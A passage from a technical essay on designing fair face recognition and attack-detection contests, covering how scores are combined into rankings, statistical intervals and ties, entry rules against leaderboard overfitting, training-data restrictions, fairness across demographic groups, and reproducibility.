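|---|---|---|
| Sum of ranks | 2025 challenge, detection track | The size of the gaps between entries |
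| Average of values | Contests that rank by ACER | Whether an entry is good at everything or very uneven |
| Product of values | 2025 challenge, recognition track | Much the same, except that one value near zero ruins the total |
| One main measure, with others to break ties | MLSec 2022 | Every other measure, unless two entries tie |
| Minimum standard, then one measure | MCS 2018 | How far an entry clears or misses the standard |

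An average can also give some measures more weight. Two contests on recognising masked faces gave masked faces a quarter of the weight and other photographs three-quarters, according to *Towards Large-scale Masked Face Recognition* (2023). *Surveillance Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge* (2023) reports that the organisers of a contest on surveillance images published four measures but ranked teams by ACER alone.

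### The 2025 detection entries under each rule

The next table applies these rules to the five detectors in the 2025 challenge, with scores in brackets. The average and the product use 1 − APCER, 1 − BPCER, F1 and AUC, so higher is better for all four. Two rows use the F1 values calculated earlier for other mixes of attack and clean images.

| Rule | BioLab-0 | BioLab-1 | Team-Roma | Polish Samurai | SaeidUCC |
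|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ranks, contest's mix | 1 (7) | 2= (12) | 2= (12) | 4 (13) | 5 (16) |
| Sum of ranks, 10 attacks per clean image | 1 (7) | 2 (10) | 4 (14) | 3 (13) | 5 (16) |
| Sum of ranks, 1 attack per 100 clean images | 1 (8) | 3 (12) | 2 (11) | 4 (13) | 5 (16) |
| Average of the four measures | 1 (0.982) | 4 (0.922) | 2 (0.962) | 3 (0.928) | 5 (0.367) |
| Product of the four measures | 1 (0.931) | 4 (0.712) | 2 (0.854) | 3 (0.732) | 5 (0) |
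| ACER alone | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AUC alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| APCER of 1% or less, then lowest BPCER | 1 | 3 | Excluded | 2 | Excluded |
| BPCER of 1% or less, then lowest APCER | Excluded | Excluded | 1 | Excluded | 2 |

BioLab-0 wins under every rule but the last. The three entries below it change order repeatedly, and which of them comes second by sum of ranks depends only on the mix of images. BioLab-0 beats Polish Samurai on all four measures, and no other pair of entries keeps the same order on every measure. Because both of BioLab-0's error rates are lower than Polish Samurai's, it would also have the higher F1 at any mix.

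The last row excludes BioLab-0 because its threshold flagged 3.47% of clean images. Its AUC limits how many attacks it could have missed at a stricter threshold. If a detector flags 1% of clean images and misses a share m of the attacks, each missed attack scores no higher than any flagged clean image, so at least 0.01 × m of all attack-clean pairs are in the wrong order. For BioLab-0, only about 0.05% of pairs were in the wrong order, so m could be at most about 5.5%, allowing for rounding. Team-Roma missed 8.7% of attacks, although at an even stricter setting. An organiser who reset every threshold to a BPCER of 1% might therefore still have ranked BioLab-0 first.

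The choice of weights affects this ranking less than it could. In a weighted average of the two error rates, Team-Roma would overtake BioLab-0 only if APCER had less than about 26% of the weight, and BioLab-1 only if it had more than 99.7%. Publishing such a range is a simple way to show how much a result depends on the weights.

Ranking methods by how often each comes first can give absurd results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) includes this rule among the four it compares. Applied to the four measures, it would put SaeidUCC, which never flagged anything, level with BioLab-1 and ahead of Team-Roma.

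### Gaps and extra entrants

A sum of ranks treats small and large leads alike, and it can change when another detector is entered. In this invented contest, two teams submit detectors X and Y, and the organiser adds up each detector's ranks on three kinds of attack. Y's team then submits two slightly weaker versions of Y.

| Detector | Attack 1 missed | Attack 2 missed | Attack 3 missed | Sum of ranks, X and Y only | Sum of ranks, all four |
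|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0% | 2.0% | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3% | 5 | 5 |
| Weaker version of Y | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4% | | 8 |
| Still weaker version of Y | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5% | | 11 |

X wins at first, although it misses 40% of the third kind of attack and leads by only a tenth of a point on the others. Adding weaker versions of Y then drops X to fourth on the third attack without changing Y's rank on any attack, so Y wins. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes the same effect in research papers, where a new method's weaker variants increase its apparent lead over an older method.

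The 2025 detection ranking also depended on who entered. Without BioLab-1, a variant of BioLab-0, Team-Roma would have been second with 10 points to Polish Samurai's 11. Removing BioLab-0 instead would have left BioLab-1, Team-Roma and Polish Samurai with 9 points each. Nothing suggests that the team behind both BioLab entries submitted two versions to gain an advantage, but organisers who use rank sums could count only each team's best entry when assigning ranks.

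A 2024 face recognition contest shows how much a sum of ranks can hide. Entrants trained systems on synthetic faces, and the organisers ranked the systems on seven test sets. They combined the ranks by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to adding them (Otroshi Shahreza, Ecabert and colleagues, 2024, *SDFR*). The table gives the official places from the leaderboard that the Swiss research institute Idiap published, with rank sums and plain averages calculated from the leaderboard's figures. The columns for two of the test sets, IJB-B and IJB-C, give the percentage of same-person pairs accepted at a false accept rate of one in 10,000.

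| Entry | Official place | Sum of ranks | Average of seven sets | IJB-B | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD-IDiff-Face | 1 | 7 | 82.1 | 64.4 | 68.0 |
| APhi | 2 | 20 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| BOVIFOCR-UFPR | 3 | 22 | 66.0 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| BioLab | 4 | 27 | 78.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| BiDA-PRA | 5 | 29 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 58.3 |

BOVIFOCR-UFPR placed third, though a plain average of the scores would have put it last. Its system rejected about seven in eight genuine pairs at the strict setting, and it would still have placed third if it had rejected all of them. It lost only one rank on IJB-B for finishing 45 points behind the next entry, and it gained one on another test set for a lead of 0.05 points.

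The average has its own bias, however, because it mostly follows the sets with the widest spread. The other four entries differ by 1.2 points on LFW and 9.7 on IJB-C. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, warn that one test can dominate an average this way, and that an average favours progress on whichever tests are easiest to improve on. Here, the widest spread happened to be on the tests that matter most to a bank.

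### What voting theory says

If each measure is a voter that ranks the entries, combining measures is the same problem as running an election. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, propose voting rules as a replacement for the average score. No such rule is perfect, because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With three or more entries, a rule that uses only the order of the entries on each measure can't meet all of these conditions:

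- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the orders are.
- It places A above B if every measure does.
- It orders A and B without regard to any other entry.
- It doesn't let one measure decide everything.

A sum of ranks fails the third condition, and ranking by a main measure fails the fourth. The theorem does not apply to averages and products, because they use the values themselves, but they have the scale problem just described.

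Majority voting, which places A above B if A is better on more of the measures, fails the first condition because it can produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models answering logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a widely used test. When they averaged ranks instead, adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 subjects. These counts show that both problems are easy to find, but not how often they spoil a ranking, because the researchers were searching for such cases.

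Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions under which majority voting works. One is that the entries can be ordered so that each measure ranks one entry highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. Detectors that differ mainly in how readily they flag images might meet this condition when ordered from strict to lax.

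The 2025 detectors don't quite fit on such a line, but majority voting still produces no circle. BioLab-0 beats every other entry on at least three of the four measures, and every other entry beats SaeidUCC on three. Among BioLab-1, Team-Roma and Polish Samurai, each entry beats each of the others on two measures and loses on two. Majority voting therefore gives a winner, a three-way tie for second and a last place, and the order of any two entries doesn't depend on who else took part. Like a sum of ranks, majority voting ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and it would also have put BOVIFOCR-UFPR third.

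Adding more varied tests doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Hardt examined 18 collections of tests and found that the more the tests in a collection disagreed, the more its ranking shifted after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as adding weaker models.

### How stable rankings are in practice

The most thorough evidence comes from medical imaging, where competitions are common. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 150 competitions and found ten methods of combining several measures into a final rank. It then recalculated the results of 56 tasks from 2015 in which entrants outlined organs or other structures. In one task, switching between two versions of the same distance measure moved the last of ten entries to first place.

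They also tested the effect of chance by bootstrapping. They drew test cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set was as large as the original, then ranked the entries again, and repeated this many times. With the most common measure, first place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if a single test case had been left out. Rankings were more stable when the organisers averaged each entry's results before ranking than when they ranked the entries on every case and combined the ranks.

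A typical medical task had only about 20 test cases, so the ranking in a face contest with thousands of images should be much less sensitive to any one image. Ranking stability varies even among medical contests. According to *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), the winner of a contest on outlining lymph nodes came first in every bootstrap sample. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) reports a contest in which chance could not explain the top two places, but the order of places three to nine meant little. Combining measures can also help, since *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022) reports that two measures together ranked entries more stably than either alone.

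A final ranking doesn't show whether the entrants clearly differed or were ordered by chance. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2019) describes two simulated contests with five entrants each. Both produced the same ranking, although in one each entrant was clearly better than the next, and in the other all five drew their scores from the same random distribution.

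### Chance and the number of images

For a share p measured on n independent images, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 points, from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) reports that in medical imaging research, the interval is usually wider than the improvement a paper claims.

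An organiser may still be able to tell two systems apart when their intervals overlap, because all entrants face the same images and their results can be compared image by image. Suppose two systems score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 images. If they disagree on only 30 images, the better system must be right on 25 of those and the other on 5. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 3,000 contests. If they disagree on 200 images, the split is 110 to 90, and equally good systems would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The organiser needs to keep each system's result for every image to make this comparison.

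The formula is also unreliable for error rates near zero, which good face recognition systems have. If a detector flags none of 300 clean images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the detector were certain never to raise a false alarm. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 1.3%.

In a sum of ranks, a difference that may be due to chance still counts for a full point. BioLab-1 led BioLab-0 on APCER by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. If BioLab-0 had been ahead, BioLab-1 would have had 13 points, tied with Polish Samurai, and Team-Roma would have been alone in second place.

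### Pairs that share a person

The formula assumes independent results, but two pairs of photographs that include the same person are not independent. Someone with a common kind of face may produce false matches with dozens of strangers, and someone whose only enrolled photograph is blurred may fail every comparison. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of a measured false match rate when the test compares everyone with everyone else:

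Variance = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

G is the number of people, V is the variance of the result for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between the results for two pairs that share a person. The term containing V shrinks roughly as 1/G², but the term containing C shrinks only as 1/G, so in a large test the second term dominates even when C is small.

One photograph of each of 1,000 people gives 499,500 pairs of different people. At a false match rate of 1%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.03 percentage points if the pairs were independent. If pairs that share a person have a correlation of just 0.01, the interval widens to ±0.13 points, and the test is only as informative as about 24,000 independent pairs.

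Resampling by person takes this into account. One version that Fogliato and colleagues tested, the double-or-nothing bootstrap, amounts to the following procedure:

1. Toss a coin for each person and keep those who get heads, along with all their photographs and every altered version of them.
2. Keep a different-person pair only if both people remain.
3. Recalculate the threshold, every entry's scores and the ranking on what is left.
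4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the values for each score is its interval, and the share of repeats an entry wins shows how secure its place is.

An older method draws people at random and includes all their comparisons, even those with people it didn't draw. Its confidence intervals for false matches are too narrow. When Fogliato and colleagues simulated two equally accurate systems on 50 people with five photographs each, this method could have led a tester to conclude that one was worse. Resampling of any kind becomes unreliable when errors are very rare, so they recommend using the Wilson interval then, with the number of pairs reduced to the equivalent number of independent pairs.

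This matters for attack contests because they often reuse a few people many times. At MLSec 2022, each of the ten people appeared in 18 of the 90 attacks, so the contest provides little evidence about other people. In the 2025 challenge, the 44,000 evasion attacks came from only 11,000 pairs. Tremoço and colleagues don't give the number of people, so readers can't calculate reliable intervals for the results. Resampling people also doesn't show how the ranking would change with different attack methods, and that test had only four.

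### When to declare a tie

Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against confusing statistical significance with practical importance. A statistical test will detect a difference that no user would notice if there are enough images, and miss one that matters if there are too few. Wiesenfarth and colleagues also caution that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two entries are equal.

An organiser can deal with both by deciding before the contest how large a difference matters, for example half a percentage point of BPCER at a fixed APCER, and then using resampling to calculate an interval for the difference between two entries. If the whole interval lies within half a point of zero, the entries are practically equal. If it lies entirely on one side of zero and reaches beyond half a point, one entry is ahead. If it includes zero and reaches beyond half a point, the test was too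 small to distinguish these cases, and the organiser should report the tie as unresolved. By this standard, the leaders of MLSec 2022, whose average confidence differed by about 0.00002, would almost certainly have tied.

A comparison of two entries should use only their scores. Benavoli and colleagues construct a case in which two methods each win on 10 of 20 data sets by the same margin. A common test based on average ranks shows no significant difference between them, but the difference becomes significant when three other methods are added to the comparison.

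Comparing every pair of entries also produces false alarms. Ten entries make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair with a 5% error rate would find about two differences. Holm's procedure, which Wiesenfarth and colleagues suggest, corrects for this. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

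Ties can also overlap, as A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, although A is clearly better than C. To handle this in a 2025 contest on models for brain scans, Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, worked down the ranking and grouped entries that did not differ significantly into tiers. One track's ten entries and the organisers' own comparison models formed five tiers, with the winner alone in the top one. For awarding a prize, it is simpler to compare each entry only with the leader and let all those that don't differ significantly from it share first place.

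If a sponsor insists on a single winner, the rules should state the tie-break in advance. Tremoço and colleagues listed BioLab-1 second and Team-Roma third, although both had 12 points, and their paper doesn't give a tie-break rule. Under the convention Wiesenfarth and colleagues describe, tied entries share the better place, so both teams would have been second.

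## Making the contest fair to entrants and across groups of people

Even a careful ranking means little if one team has seen the test images or tried far more versions of its entry than the others. Organisers set entry rules to prevent this. The rules SPARTA published for SAFAIR 2021, which the Technical University of Munich (TUM) ran, cover most of the usual abuses.

| SAFAIR's rule | Abuse it prevents |
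|---|---|
| The 1,000 test images stay secret until the end | Training on the test images or working out the answers by hand |
| Three submissions per contest, of which the best counts | Trying many versions until one scores well by luck |
| One email address per entrant | Getting around the submission limit |
| Attacks must alter all 1,000 images within four hours | Winning through very long computation |
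| A defence must always give the same answer for the same image | Winning on one lucky run |
| A defence must be stateless, keeping nothing from one image to the next | Using other test images as clues |
| Nobody may attack and defend on the same task | Tailoring a defence to one's own attack |
| TUM employees may not enter | Using inside knowledge |

Some of these rules also exclude legitimate methods. A real service could detect that someone was sending hundreds of nearly identical photographs, but a stateless defence can't. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the second-placed defence in the 2017 NIPS contest resized and padded each image at random. SAFAIR's rules would have forbidden this unless the team fixed the random choices in advance.

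SPARTA's wording is also loose in places. Its rule requiring stateless models adds that they should not memorise the training images, which is a separate requirement and hard to check. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had a clearer rule. According to AIcrowd, its classifiers had to be stateless and "act on one image at a time".

SAFAIR's four-hour time limit works out at 14.4 seconds per image. The 2018 challenge allowed 90 seconds, but its attacks also had to query the defences. Unlike AIcrowd, SPARTA did not name the graphics processor that the organisers would use, so SAFAIR entrants could not know how much computation would fit into the time limit. The SAFAIR rules also do not give the size of the penalty for exceeding it.

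The two contests also treated the organisers' colleagues differently. Employees of Google Brain and of the Bethge lab, which helped organise the 2018 challenge, could enter but not win prizes. This rule lets strong researchers take part, but they keep any inside knowledge they have, and their entries can still push others down the ranking. A total ban is safer when the entrants' own institution chose the secret images.

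Changing the rules midway can be unfair too. SAFAIR's organisers extended the deadline twice, moving it from 15 May to 13 June. The limit of three submissions applied to the whole contest, so a team that had used all three by the original deadline gained nothing from the extra four weeks.

### How repeated submissions inflate a score

Suppose entrants have to label 1,000 images as clean or altered, and one of them guesses at random. The expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The best of three independent sets of guesses scores 51.3% on average.

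An entrant who sees the score of every attempt can do better. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method that submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each image. Each set it keeps is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate expected scores for the 1,000 images.

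| Submissions | Best single guess | Majority vote | Either one on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 71% | 50% |

After 1,000 submissions, an entrant with no detector appears to be right 71% of the time. Honest entrants can also end up with inflated scores if they keep every change that raises their score. SAFAIR's limit of three submissions allows little of this inflation, especially since three versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so their scores vary less by chance than the scores of three sets of guesses.

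Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less. If η is the smallest improvement that counts, the organiser handles each submission as follows:

1. Measure its error on the hidden images.
2. If the error is lower than the team's displayed error by more than η, display the new error, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, leave the displayed error as it was.

An entrant who submits 1,000 random guesses now learns almost nothing, because only about seven of them would set a new record even if η were zero. The worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it roughly triples when submissions increase from 1,000 to 10,000. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows by only about 10% over the same increase.

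Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version sets η to s/√n, where n is the number of images and s is the standard deviation of the image-by-image difference between the new entry and the team's previous best. If the two entries disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, the new one must be right on roughly ten more of those 100 than the old one, for example 56 against 44.

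They tested this version on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth places changed. The test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it is weaker evidence of the benefit because the teams had hardly overfitted.

The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test images needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. SAFAIR's rule of one email address is weak protection because a second address is free. Anti-BAD's *Competition Rules* instead allow each person to join only one team and disqualify every team involved in a violation.

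### How often overfitting happens

Overfitting has been milder in practice than the theory suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of over 100 Kaggle competitions that compared the rankings entrants saw during the contest with the final rankings on separate data and found little substantial overfitting. When researchers collected new test images for two standard collections of general photographs, accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026).

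In some competitions, however, there are large gaps between the public and final scores, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows. Very small test sets are a particular worry. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk.

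Blum and Hardt suggest that the record is good because entrants who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several measures, because an entry can set a new best score on one combination of measures but not on others.

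Allouah and Duchi tested a version of the voting attack on four collections of language-model tests. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When it showed per-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a face contest would normally allow. Allouah and Duchi also leave open how often ordinary entrants run into the problem. An organiser who wants to show APCER, BPCER, F1 and AUC during a contest should still limit submissions more tightly than one who shows a single score.

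The simplest protection is to keep some images for a final test that each team takes once. Kaggle does this by splitting the hidden set into a public part and a private one. If SAFAIR had used 300 of its 1,000 images for the leaderboard and 700 for the final test, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 80% would have widened only slightly, from ±2.5 to ±3.0 points.

### Whose data the entrants may use

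More data usually makes a better recogniser, so a rule on training data can matter as much as the scoring formula. In the 2025 challenge, Team-Roma pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, although Tremoço and colleagues state in their abstract that every team used only the supplied data.

It isn't clear that Team-Roma broke a rule. Neither the organisers' call for entries, in IAPR's *Competitions*, nor Biometric Update's report on the launch mentions a restriction on training data, though the call refers readers to the challenge's own website. The organisers may have allowed pretrained networks and required only that teams develop their defences on the supplied images, in which case the error is in the abstract rather than the entry.

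Either way, the ranking compares teams whose recognisers may have been trained on very different data. Tremoço and colleagues don't say what training data the other teams used. A team that took the sentence in the abstract literally would have had to train its recogniser on CelebA and LFW alone.

The rules of the 2024 contest on synthetic faces show how specific a restriction has to be. Idiap's *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition (SDFR) Competition* (2023) bans real photographs with identity labels, such as those in CASIA-WebFace, at every stage, and also bans starting from a network that someone else trained on such photographs. Entrants could use an existing recogniser to help generate synthetic faces, but could not train their own system to copy its embeddings. Without that last rule, a team could have gotten most of the benefit of the banned data indirectly.

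Organisers can also run separate tracks. Idiap's first track fixed the network design and allowed at most a million synthetic images, while the second restricted neither. A contest on detecting fake identity cards had one track that compared methods trained on a common database and another that did not restrict training data, according to Facephi's *Registrations open for the PAD-ID Card 2025 Challenge* (2025). IJCB (2026) forbids outside data in its contest on adapting general-purpose image models to faces, and offers one track with the full training set and another with a small part of it.

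A closed track gives the better comparison of methods, because a difference in score is less likely to come from a difference in data. Entries in an open track are closer to the systems a bank could buy. For a contest on defences, it may be better than either for the organiser to supply one pretrained recogniser and have every team add its defence to it. If the 2025 challenge had done this, its results would have shown whether Team-Roma's blur was a better defence than Gradient Ascent's image restoration.

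### Several entries from one team

A team with two entries has two chances to win. It can also submit a cautious version and a risky one, then take credit for whichever does better. In the 2025 challenge, two entries from BioLab took first and second place in detection, and two from Gradient Ascent took second and third in recognition.

The organisers had promised to invite the top three teams in each track to help write up the results, according to Biometric Update. If only each team's best entry had counted, Polish Samurai would have placed third in detection and SaeidUCC third in recognition. Of the competing teams, only BioLab, Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent are represented among the paper's authors, so the double entries may have kept Polish Samurai and SaeidUCC from being invited.

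Idiap let people belong to more than one team if the teams used "substantially different" approaches. BioLab's two entries, both versions of one design, would probably not have met that condition. Idiap counted only each team's last submission. This removes the advantage of picking the best of several results if the final test uses different images from the leaderboard. Otherwise, a team can resubmit its best model.

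*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen without such limits on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers by language models. A few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the selection effect is the same as with the random guesses.

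### Unequal computing power

SAFAIR's four-hour limit restricts how long an attack may run during scoring, but not how long a team may spend developing it. A lab with a hundred processors can train many surrogate models and submit the best result. Anti-BAD has the same gap because it allowed unlimited computing during development but limited the test phase to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Organisers can narrow the gap by fixing the network design, as Idiap did in its first track, or by giving entrants computing time. According to AIcrowd, the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge offered $15,000 in cloud credits to the top 20 teams in each track, or $250 per team if shared equally across its three tracks. These credits went to teams that were already doing well. Giving every team a smaller sum at registration would do more for a student without a graphics processor, though some of it would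 go to people who never submit anything.

### Submitting answers or submitting code

Keeping labels secret is not enough if entrants have the test images, because they may be able to work out the labels. In a detection contest, some alterations, such as a black grid across a face, are visible to anyone. If the organisers made the test images from a public collection such as LFW, an entrant could also find the original photograph and subtract it from the test image. Any difference beyond the effects of ordinary file compression would reveal even a faint alteration.

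Entrants in VQualA 2025, a contest on judging the quality of face photographs, raised concerns about label leakage because the test data had been released. In response, the organisers announced on 5 June 2025 that teams would submit their networks instead of predicted scores, and that the organisers would run the networks themselves (sizhuoma, 2025, *Updated evaluation scheme for the Testing Phase*).

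The change took about four weeks to settle. Entrants asked for a missing software library and objected that the organisers' code prepared images in a way that didn't suit their networks, so the organisers rewrote that step twice. The second revision introduced an error that made some networks appear to need about ten times as much computation as they did, which mattered because the contest limited computation. The organisers fixed it within four hours of the first complaint. Organisers who plan to run submitted code should publish the testing environment at the start and let teams try it with a dummy entry.

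One entrant also asked how a simple baseline performed on both sets of images. The baseline scored 0.92 on the validation images and 0.83 on the test images. Without those scores, a team whose score dropped by 0.09 might have concluded that it had overfitted, when the test images were probably harder.

### Differences between groups of people

The rules so far protect entrants from each other, but a contest can also be unfair to the people in the photographs if it rewards a system that protects some of them much better than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of 900 photographs from one group and on 50% of 100 photographs from another. The overall success rate is 14%, which hides the 50% rate in the smaller group.

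Even without an attack, face recognition systems differ in accuracy by race, ethnicity and gender (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025, *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition*). In *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied tools that alter photographs to stop these systems from identifying people. They found that the tools are less effective for faces in minority groups because embeddings cluster by demographic group. This makes it harder for people in those groups to evade a border agency's system, but it also gives them less protection when they use the tools for privacy.

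The success rate of impersonation depends on both the attacker and the target. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022), attackers used make-up to pass as anyone in a gallery of 40 or 50 people, and succeeded more often when the gallery included someone of their gender and ethnicity. Testing random pairs can therefore understate the danger. With four equally large groups, about a quarter of random pairs come from the same group. If impersonation succeeds for 30% of those pairs and 10% of the others, the average is 15%, but an attacker who picks a target from their own group succeeds 30% of the time.

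Studies of related tasks also find gaps between groups. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) tested systems that estimate whether someone is old enough for a service. Adding beard stubble changed the decision for 24% of Indian subjects, the highest rate of any group, while lipstick had the most effect on Black subjects, at 11.4%. East Asian subjects were among the least affected throughout. Because the most affected group depended on the alteration, an organiser can't test one kind and assume that the others follow the same pattern.

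Small tests can't show whether attacks work equally well across groups of people. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that attacks made models that interpret pictures confuse one White celebrity with another 62% of the time, but succeeded at most 29% of the time when either person was Black. Each of these groups had only three people, which the paper itself calls too few for meaningful conclusions. MLSec 2022, with ten celebrities in all, would have had the same problem.

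Detectors need the same check for false alarms. *FIDA* (2026), which studies hidden triggers planted in face networks, points out that glasses, facial hair and lip colour occur naturally and vary with age, culture and gender expression. A detector that learned to associate glasses with attacks would flag honest people who wear them. An organiser should therefore publish BPCER for each group as well as the attack results.

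### The FRCSyn rule

FRCSyn, another contest on training recognition systems with synthetic faces, builds the differences between groups into the score. In two of its four sub-tasks, the winner is the system with the highest

Trade-off accuracy = mean accuracy across groups − standard deviation across groups

The table applies this to four invented systems, with accuracies in percent.

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Trade-off accuracy |
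|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Q | 91 | 91 | 91 | 99 | 93 | 3.5 | 89.5 |
| R | 96 | 96 | 96 | 84 | 93 | 5.2 | 87.8 |
| S | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 0 | 86.0 |

The rule ranks Q above R, as its designers presumably wanted, because the two have the same mean but R is much less accurate for one group than for the others. But P beats Q, although Q is more accurate for every group. The standard deviation penalises an unusually good result as much as an unusually bad one, so Q's team could win by making its system worse for group 4. The rule can also favour the system with the lowest accuracy for any single group, since R beats S although R is only 84% accurate for group 4.

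Ranking by the lowest group accuracy avoids both problems and gives the order Q, P, S, R, but it tends to understate accuracy when groups are small. If a system is truly 90% accurate for all four groups and the test has 100 independent pairs from each, the lowest of the four results will average about 87% by chance alone. Under the FRCSyn rule, chance differences between the groups would also lower the same system's score by two to three points.

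To apply either rule to attacks, an organiser can replace accuracy with the share of attacks that the system resists, measured at one threshold for everyone. The organiser should report each group's clean error rates alongside this share. Otherwise, a group with many ordinary false matches would seem especially vulnerable to impersonation.

Tremoço and colleagues report no results by group for the 2025 challenge, although their test was large enough for a rough comparison. If its 11,000 same-person pairs had been split evenly among eight groups, each group would have had 1,375 pairs, and an attack success rate of 31% within a group would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.4 points. Some pairs probably share a person, which would make the interval somewhat wider.

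## Making results reproducible

Reproducing a competition's results can mean three things, each of which requires different material: rerunning an entry and getting the same score, recomputing the ranking from the entries' outputs, or finding out whether the conclusion holds for other faces and other systems.

| Aim | What the organiser has to release |
|---|---|
| Rerun an entry | Its code and trained network, the test images, the software versions, any random seeds, the threshold and the scoring program |
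| Recompute the ranking | Every entry's score for every image or pair, the correct answers, the attack method used, anonymous labels for the people, and the rules for weights and ties |
| Repeat the finding elsewhere | The attack programs and their settings, the way the organiser chose the photographs, and the limits on queries and alterations |

Rerunning an entry shows whether the organiser ran it correctly, but it does not reveal a bad scoring formula, which gives the same bad score every time. Recomputing the ranking lets others check the scoring formula without the photographs or the entrants' code. Neither check shows whether the result depended on the particular faces used.

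An organiser should say how large a difference in score still counts as reproducing the result, even for an exact rerun. Tremoço and colleagues report that BioLab's two detectors in the 2025 challenge used different thresholds partly because one calculated with 16-bit numbers and the other with 32-bit numbers.

### Software that stops running

The organisers of MCS 2018 gave entrants the hidden model as a compiled program. The second-place team, atmyre and colleagues, used a version that needed the Ubuntu 16.04 operating system, Python 3.5 and CUDA 9.0 (software for running calculations on graphics processors). Python 3.5 has had no updates since 2020. Without the source code, nobody can adapt the program to newer software, so a tester has to rebuild the old environment.

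The team made this easier by publishing a recipe for a container, which packages a program with the software it needs, and by linking to backup copies of the black box, the data and its own trained networks. But a container still depends on the host computer's graphics driver and processor, and the links may break. The repository, snakers4's *msc-2018-final* (2018), is only 251 KB, too small to hold a million photographs. It was created on 7 June 2018 and last changed two days later.

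The instructions also contain small mistakes. The headings of two training scripts are swapped, and the list of training times names a DenseNet169 although the script trains a DenseNet161. The team also published its original log of training commands, which includes a note about accidentally training for three passes through the data with some layers frozen. An untidy log like this records what the team did, which a cleaned-up script may not.

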